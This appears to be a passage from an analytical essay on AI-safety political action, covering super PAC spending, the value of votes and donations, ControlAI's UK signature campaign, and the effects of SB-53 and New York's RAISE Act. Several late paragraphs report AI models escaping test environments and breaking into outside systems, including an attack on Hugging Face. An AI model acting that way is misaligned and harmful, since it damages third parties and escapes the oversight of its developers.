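| Advertising and other direct spending on federal candidates | $37.3 million (Citation Needed) | $26.4 million (Transformer) |
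| All midterm spending | At least $54 million (NDTV Profit) | Over $63 million (NDTV Profit) |

Leading the Future's $140 million probably includes pledges and money held by its 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors. NDTV Profit describes the sum as "committed", and some of it, such as Brockman's second gift, may never have arrived. The figure of $80.8 million raised is easier to check. If the network had about $20 million of that left, it spent around $60 million, which is consistent with the estimated spending of at least $54 million.

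Direct spending on federal candidates is lower because it excludes overheads, state races such as Donalds's, issue advertisements, and transfers to other groups, including $3 million that Public First gave to a committee supporting Wiener. These items could explain much of the gap between Public First's $26.4 million in direct spending and the group's own figure of $63 million, which outsiders cannot fully check.

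Citation Needed's figures for the two networks' spending in the New York primary add up to $21.4 million, close to Sledge's total of $21.3 million. The other two super PACs bring the total to about $27 million. Stan cites a total of $79 million spent by the two networks and smaller groups across 68 congressional races. That is far less than the $166 million that Fairshake spent, or the more than $445 million that Elon Musk put into the election.

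Both networks are already large, so a $1,000 donation would add little to either. Giving the money directly to a candidate seems better, because the campaign controls how it is spent and wealthy donors face the same contribution limit.

### The value of an hour or a vote

Volunteers can compare their time with a donation by estimating how many votes each would win. In April, Neyman guessed that canvassing or phoning strangers for Bores would gain one vote per five to ten hours. He called this guess "pretty uninformed", but it is not far from Working America's figure of one vote per three and a half hours. He guessed that talking to people the volunteer already knew in the district might gain one vote an hour.

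The chance that one extra vote decides an election is roughly the chance of losing by fewer than N votes, divided by N. Neyman's October estimate gives 1.6% / 1,000, or 1 in 62,500. The table uses his April estimate, which gives about 1 in 50,000. The last column again assumes that a win for Bores reduced existential risk by 1 in 5,000.

| Action | Votes gained | Chance of changing the result | Equivalent donation | Reduction in risk |
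|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving $3,500 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | $3,500 | 1 in 50 million |
| Voting | 1 | 1 in 50,000 | $700 | 1 in 250 million |
| Canvassing strangers for ten hours | 1–2 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 25,000 | $700–$1,400 | 1 in 250 million to 1 in 125 million |
| Talking to acquaintances for ten hours | 10 | 1 in 5,000 | $7,000 | 1 in 25 million |

On these figures, an hour of canvassing was worth a donation of $70 to $140. Neyman advised people to volunteer if they valued their time at less than $100 an hour. A person who spent half an hour voting for Bores helped him as much as a $700 donor, and someone who switched from Lasher to Bores helped twice as much. If Neyman's price per vote was too low, as the primary result suggests, an hour of volunteering was worth an even larger donation.

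Few people could use the most effective option, because most do not know ten persuadable voters in one Manhattan district. Canvassing strangers also takes some preparation. One first-time canvasser for Bores found that many people who stopped to talk had a grievance about another issue in New York politics. Another volunteer kept about 90% of conversations on AI.

These values apply only to a close race in which the candidates differ on AI. Neither Bores nor Lasher was at risk of losing the seat to a Republican, so a vote in the November general election was worth almost nothing compared with one in the June primary. People in safe districts should therefore vote in the dominant party's primary if the rules allow it. If no candidate there has a clear position on AI safety, they can base their vote on other issues.

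### The career cost of a public donation

Neyman believed that the Trump administration was already applying loyalty tests to some applicants for government jobs and was probably checking public donation records for at least some posts. A donation is worth this risk if

g > p × d × L

where g is the increase in the candidate's chance of winning, p is the chance that the donor will seek a federal job, d is the chance that the donation will cost them that job, and L is the good they would have done in it, as a share of the good the candidate would do in office.

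Suppose a technical researcher has a 10% chance of seeking a federal job, a donation to a Democrat has a 10% chance of ruling them out, and their work in that job would do 3% as much good as electing Bores. The expected loss from donating is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.03% of the good of electing Bores, less than the roughly 0.07% that $7,000 added to his chance of winning on launch day. For a policy researcher with a 50% chance of seeking a federal job and a 20% chance of being ruled out by the donation, the expected loss is 0.3%, so donating does more harm than good. By April, a $3,500 donation added only about 0.01%, so it was no longer worth the risk even for the technical researcher.

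These inputs are invented, but Neyman reached similar conclusions in October from his own calculation. He thought donating was probably right for most technical researchers and a close call for people working on AI governance. He advised both groups against small donations if they had not recently given to Democrats. A $250 donation does about a twenty-eighth as much good as a $7,000 one, but it may look just as bad to someone checking an applicant's loyalty.

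Some readers thought he was exaggerating the danger. One pointed out that JD Vance became vice president after calling Trump an idiot, but an ordinary applicant cannot win back the president's favour in person, as Vance did. Another reader had heard from government employees that the administration was checking applicants for past support of Democrats. Neither claim shows how often people have lost or been refused a job because of a donation.

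The possible harm is more serious for immigrants. Neyman guessed that giving to Democrats carried a 1–2% chance of preventing a green card holder from becoming a citizen. That seems a large risk to take for at most a 1-in-1,500 chance of changing the result of a primary. A green card holder could volunteer for a campaign instead, since campaigns do not list unpaid volunteers as donors.

A political donation is very unlikely to harm the career of a nurse or shop owner who never expects to work for the federal government. They also have less reason to worry that a future employer will read the donation record. However, anyone can look up their name, and they may not want their neighbours or customers to know how they vote.

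## Campaigns to change AI law

Between elections, campaigners try to persuade sitting lawmakers. Researchers cannot randomly assign laws to countries, so most of the evidence comes from case reports. The cases below help show whether a person's action leads to a policy. The few laws that have passed also provide early evidence on whether AI developers change their conduct in response.

### How to judge a claim of influence

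A campaign's claim to have influenced a law is more believable if lawmakers changed position soon after hearing from it. Participants' accounts also help, especially from people with no reason to flatter the campaign, such as a minister who admits that its letters changed her mind. But something else may have caused the change, such as a scandal in the news or a rival group's lobbying.

Evidence should change our minds only as far as it would be surprising if the campaign had made no difference:

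odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the campaign mattered / chance of it if the campaign did not)

Suppose the odds that a campaign caused a new clause in a bill start at 1 to 4. If the clause copies the campaign's unusual wording, and such copying is perhaps eight times as likely if the campaign caused the clause as if it didn't, the odds rise to 2 to 1. The campaign's own claim of credit barely changes the odds, because campaigns claim credit whether or not they had any effect.

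### ControlAI's signatures

ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It asks British politicians to sign a statement that describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, mentions the risk of extinction, and includes a call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems but not for a ban.

The fullest account of the campaign is an evaluation co-written by lgonza of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. It reports that 125 politicians signed in the 16 months to May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 staff worked on the UK briefings, and they held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians they met who had not already signed, 48.5% did so afterwards.

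At that rate, 160 meetings would produce at most 78 signatures. The other 47 or so politicians must have signed another way, for example by replying to an email or agreeing before the briefing began. Three people working for 16 months comes to about eight person-days per signature. If each person cost £100,000 a year including overheads, each signature cost about £3,200.

The campaign may have taken longer than 16 months. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she and her ControlAI colleagues began briefing politicians and asking for support in September 2024, not December. Counting from September lowers the rate from 7.8 signatures a month to about 6.

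ControlAI almost certainly caused the signatures, because politicians had to be shown the statement before they could sign it. It is less clear whether ControlAI changed anyone's mind. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse, so the 48.5% figure would not apply to the rest of Parliament.

The campaign offers some evidence in the dispute over tone between PauseAI and 80,000 Hours. MPs and staff who saw an early draft of the statement told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 politicians then signed a statement that did. A milder statement might have attracted more signatures, but ControlAI did not test one.

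### What the supporters' emails added

Members of the public can use ControlAI's online tool to email their MP. The group's British subscribers, about 50,000 people, sent more than 10,000 emails. lgonza credits these emails with 5 to 10 signatures, or about one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

That seems a weaker result than in the New Hampshire experiment, where about three emails per legislator seemed to change votes, although 10,000 emails are only about 15 for each of the 650 MPs. New Hampshire legislators also had to vote one way or the other, while MPs can ignore a statement about human extinction without consequence. Peers, who supplied more than a third of the signatures, have no constituents to email them.

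The emails look better per hour. If each took two minutes, supporters spent 33 to 67 hours per signature, about the same as eight days of staff time. This depends on a rough estimate of who deserves credit for each signature. García Martínez believes that constituents' emails also made the issue more prominent and helped her team get meetings, which would mean the emails deserve more credit than estimated. But an MP who signed after an email might have signed at a later briefing anyway.

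More than 30,000 people across the United States and Britain had sent over 160,000 messages by January 2026, according to ControlAI's founder, writing as Andrea (2026). The total shows that the tool makes messages easy to send, but it doesn't measure what they achieved.

### Comparison with other British campaigns

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns. The monthly rates in the table follow from the evaluation's totals.

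| Campaign | What supporters did | Total | Time | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | Signed a parliamentary motion | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a vote on EU membership | Backed a referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | Backed the bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
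| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 |
| Results UK, against global poverty | Joined parliamentary groups | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 576 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledged their votes | 223,737 voters | 12 months | 18,645 |

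The evaluation concludes that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer staff and on a much less familiar issue. But the ranking depends heavily on who is counted. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 2.9 a month, the same rate as Zero Hour and well below the People's Pledge. Averaging over decades also makes the older campaigns look slow, because willing supporters tend to join early.

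The Big Ask is the most encouraging comparison for letter-writers. Friends of the Earth persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, or roughly 485 for each MP who signed the motion. The government added a climate bill to its programme 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became the Climate Change Act 2008. But the campaign had a coalition of over 100 organisations, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

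The evaluation comes from people with close ties to ControlAI, the group it assesses. It discloses that ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community and commented on the draft. It concludes that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, but a count of signatures can't show that without evidence of what the signatures changed.

They also compiled ministers' published meetings from late 2024 to the end of 2025. The AI industry had at least 530 meetings across all departments, and ControlAI had about one. Ministers at the science and technology department met industry almost nine times for every meeting with anyone else. A meeting does not prove influence, and ControlAI was mostly approaching backbenchers. Backbenchers can start a debate, but they depend on ministers to give a bill enough time to pass.

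### Debates, amendments and a bill

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates in which members raised the threat from superintelligence. In one, on January 8, a peer urged the government to recognise an extinction threat, keep superintelligence from being developed in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Those are almost exactly ControlAI's demands, so it clearly seems to influence what some peers say.

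Its influence on ministers was harder to see. In November 2025 a minister told Parliament there was considerable debate about superintelligence but that people should take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). When Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, asked about it in February 2026, the minister again spoke of "considerable debate" and pointed to the work of the government's AI Security Institute (Hansard (2026)).

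The campaign next tried to change a cybersecurity bill. On March 18 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment, NC12, which he had drafted with ControlAI's help. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Lord Clement-Jones, another ControlAI supporter, later proposed similar powers in the Lords. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the government rejected the idea, saying that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking a system at home would not stop people misusing it elsewhere.

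On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. It would create criminal offences, restrict the inputs needed to build superintelligence, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill but were considering narrower measures.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI's earlier statement had 93 Westminster signatories, so at least roughly a quarter of them had not gone on to endorse a ban. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for November 13, but such bills very rarely become law without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers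 seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### Whether ControlAI moved the government

In October 2026 the British government proposed new powers over AI in the same bill that NC12 would have amended. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. If Parliament grants these powers and ministers use them, they could affect developers much more than any signature has.

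The clause's timing fits the summer's AI incidents better than it fits ControlAI's campaign, though the clause came seven months after NC12, which is consistent with ControlAI's influence. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported incidents of their own. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that on October 12 the government said it wanted to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, and that it was also looking at how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents.

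Others besides ControlAI also pressed for AI powers in the bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments by Lord Tarassenko to give the AI Security Institute legal powers, and a proposal by Lord Birt for a single cybersecurity regulator. Smith's account of the government clause mentions inspection and testing, whereas ControlAI had asked for shutdown powers. If the campaign had been the main cause, the clause would probably look more like NC12.

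On November 30 Burnham went further, telling a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it and promising to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Sobel had called for AI safety to be part of that presidency, and the September letter had asked Burnham to use it to seek a treaty. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* instead credits conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. A recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry had also given Burnham reason to worry. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, before he took the job in July.

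ControlAI probably deserves most of the credit for Sobel's bill and some for the debates. It may have made ministers more ready to act when the incidents happened, which would be valuable, but the same incidents could have led to the October clause without ControlAI. Burnham's four proposed guardrails did not include a ban.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

American campaigners can claim a clearer victory, though a defensive one. In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate version tied this moratorium to federal broadband money. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

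The margin of the Senate vote exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to remove it. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, its supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it, and even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

The decisive change came in the last two days, when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise with Cruz. On June 29 she had agreed to support a five-year version with exceptions for laws that protected children and artists. The next day she sponsored the amendment that removed the whole moratorium, saying the compromise would still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives.

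Blackburn's explanation does not mention catastrophic risk. It points to child-safety groups, the music industry and conservative activists, all of whom had criticised the moratorium. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also written to Congress against the moratorium, and the Teamsters union opposed it.

Advocacy groups also asked their supporters to phone senators. Senate offices do not publish their call logs, so outsiders cannot check whether the senators who received the most calls were the most likely to change sides. Calls from Tennessee might have helped persuade Blackburn that voters shared the groups' concerns, but a call to a Democrat who already opposed the moratorium could not have changed anything.

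The vote also shows that lobbyists can lose. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. They worked on many subjects besides AI, but the industry had plenty of access to lawmakers. Its opponents won because they included Republican governors, whom Republican senators could not easily dismiss as activists.

### From SB-1047 to SB-53

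California's SB-1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. AI safety groups co-sponsored the bill, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. OpenAI, Meta, Google and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

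The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people would use them. Citizens who called their legislators may have helped the bill pass the legislature, but that was not enough to make it law.

Newsom then asked a panel of experts to advise him on regulating advanced AI. SB-53 began in January 2025 as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing centre. In June the panel recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. Scott Wiener, who had written both bills, added similar requirements to SB-53 the following month. Newsom signed it in September, after Anthropic endorsed it.

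Judging by the dates, the panel best explains the main contents of SB-53, and Newsom's veto of SB-1047 best explains why its requirements are modest. SB-1047 may still have mattered, because without it Newsom might never have appointed the panel. If so, the people who campaigned for it deserve part of the credit for SB-53. Letters sent in 2025 probably had less effect, because Newsom already had advice he was prepared to accept.

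### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, more than 150 parents sent Governor Kathy Hochul a letter asking her to sign it without changes.

Hochul signed it that month, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The new version dropped the ban on dangerous releases and followed SB-53 closely. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

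The parents' letter may have made a complete veto less likely, but there is stronger evidence that the companies influenced the text. A compromise in one state can also limit what the next state passes. Once California had a law the industry could tolerate, Hochul could offer New Yorkers the same thing and describe stricter rules as a burden.

### Preemption after the midterms

Federal efforts to override state AI laws continued after the Senate vote. Republican leaders tried and failed to add a provision overriding these laws to a defence bill in late 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to withhold some broadband funds from states with laws they considered burdensome. The order cannot repeal state laws, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much states want the money.

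In 2026 the dispute moved back to Congress. The FRONTIER Act originally limited how strict state AI rules could be, but the outline its Democratic sponsor published after the midterms would make it a minimum standard that states could exceed.

From January 2027, neither side can easily pass the law it wants, because industry needs Democratic votes for a federal ceiling on state AI laws and safety campaigners need Trump's signature for a strong federal law. If Congress does nothing, SB-53 and the RAISE Act stay in force unless a court blocks them.

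The main danger for supporters of state AI laws is that Congress will override those laws through a deal in a bill it has to pass, such as a budget. Both attempts in 2025 were made this way. A person who can call Congress only once a year should probably do it when such a bill is being considered.

Stronger federal bills are less likely to pass. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a pause on the most advanced models until a new federal department had written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the Senate and House versions were still in committee after the election. ControlAI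 has also met members of Congress, but meetings are weak evidence that it influenced this bill.

### What SB-53 requires of developers

SB-53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

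A company that violates SB-53 can be fined up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for the largest. The law also lets a company weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

The RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it could not have shown results in 2026.

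### Whether the laws have changed anything

Developers have published plans under SB-53, but this is weak evidence that the law made them more careful. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already promised to publish such plans. The law makes a difference only if it leads companies to do things they would not have done voluntarily, which could include keeping that promise.

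An early dispute showed that SB-53 may be hard to enforce, because developers write the safety plans they must follow and can word them loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

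SB-53 had been in force for six months when Hugging Face was attacked in July, and it did not prevent the attack. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice that an agent had left its test area, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack first. The law may not have required a report, because it lists loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, although other parts of the definition might apply.

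OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests for the same fault, and Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. This is better evidence for the idea behind these laws, and campaigners can reasonably argue that mandatory reports would make such checks more common. However, public accounts don't show that SB-53 caused either disclosure, and reports to California are confidential.

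California must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027. A rise in reports could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. Internal records showing that a company delayed a release or added a test because of the law would be more convincing evidence of its effect. Whistleblowers or a lawsuit might reveal such records.

Showing that the laws have reduced risk is even harder. The best available evidence would be fewer serious incidents among models of similar ability, but the laws are too new for that comparison.

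### Too weak to matter

Many campaigners for a ban think these laws do little to reduce the danger. A developer can publish its plan, report its incidents and still build a system that nobody can control. If superintelligence is as dangerous as ControlAI believes, better disclosure will not protect anyone from it. Weak laws might even help developers, who can cite them as proof that the government has dealt with the problem.

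Defenders reply that governments cannot enforce stricter rules without knowing what developers are doing. Whistleblower protections and incident reports provide some of that information, and legislators can strengthen a law later. California's law did spread to New York, as defenders would expect, but it replaced a stronger bill there, which suggests that a weak law can also become the most that other states will pass.

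Whether to campaign for a modest law or a stricter one depends partly on how soon dangerous AI systems will arrive. SB-53 could be the start of serious regulation if they are 20 years away, but if they are two years away, a law that produces its first public summary in 2027 will have little chance to be strengthened. People who expect dangerous systems soon therefore have a better reason to campaign for mandatory tests or a ban, even at much lower odds. A bill with a 1% chance of passing is worth as much as one with a 50% chance if it would reduce the risk 50 times as much.

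### The case that regulation does harm

Opponents argue that AI laws delay useful products, including tools that find software weaknesses before attackers do. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Unlike the UK, the EU has a broad AI law, so the difference of four percentage points is a rough guide to that law's effect, though other European rules, such as those on privacy, could account for some of it.

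These figures are also some of the best evidence that rules affect developers' conduct, but they show only that companies release some models later, or not at all, in places with more regulation. If a company trains the same model and releases it first in America, Europeans lose access and the risk of a takeover stays about the same.

A national ban has a similar weakness. Smith points out that Britain has no developer of its own that makes general-purpose models, though Google DeepMind does much of its research in London. If Britain alone banned superintelligence, researchers could move abroad, perhaps to somewhere with less oversight. To address this, Sobel's bill would require the government to seek an international ban, but other governments would have to agree.

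The cost argument is weaker against SB-53, because a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford to write a safety plan and small firms are exempt from most of the law. Strict rules would have much larger downsides, especially if they stopped a careful developer while a reckless one continued. Anyone asked to support a new bill should therefore check whether it covers the most advanced developers equally, and whether it would change what they build or only where they sell it.
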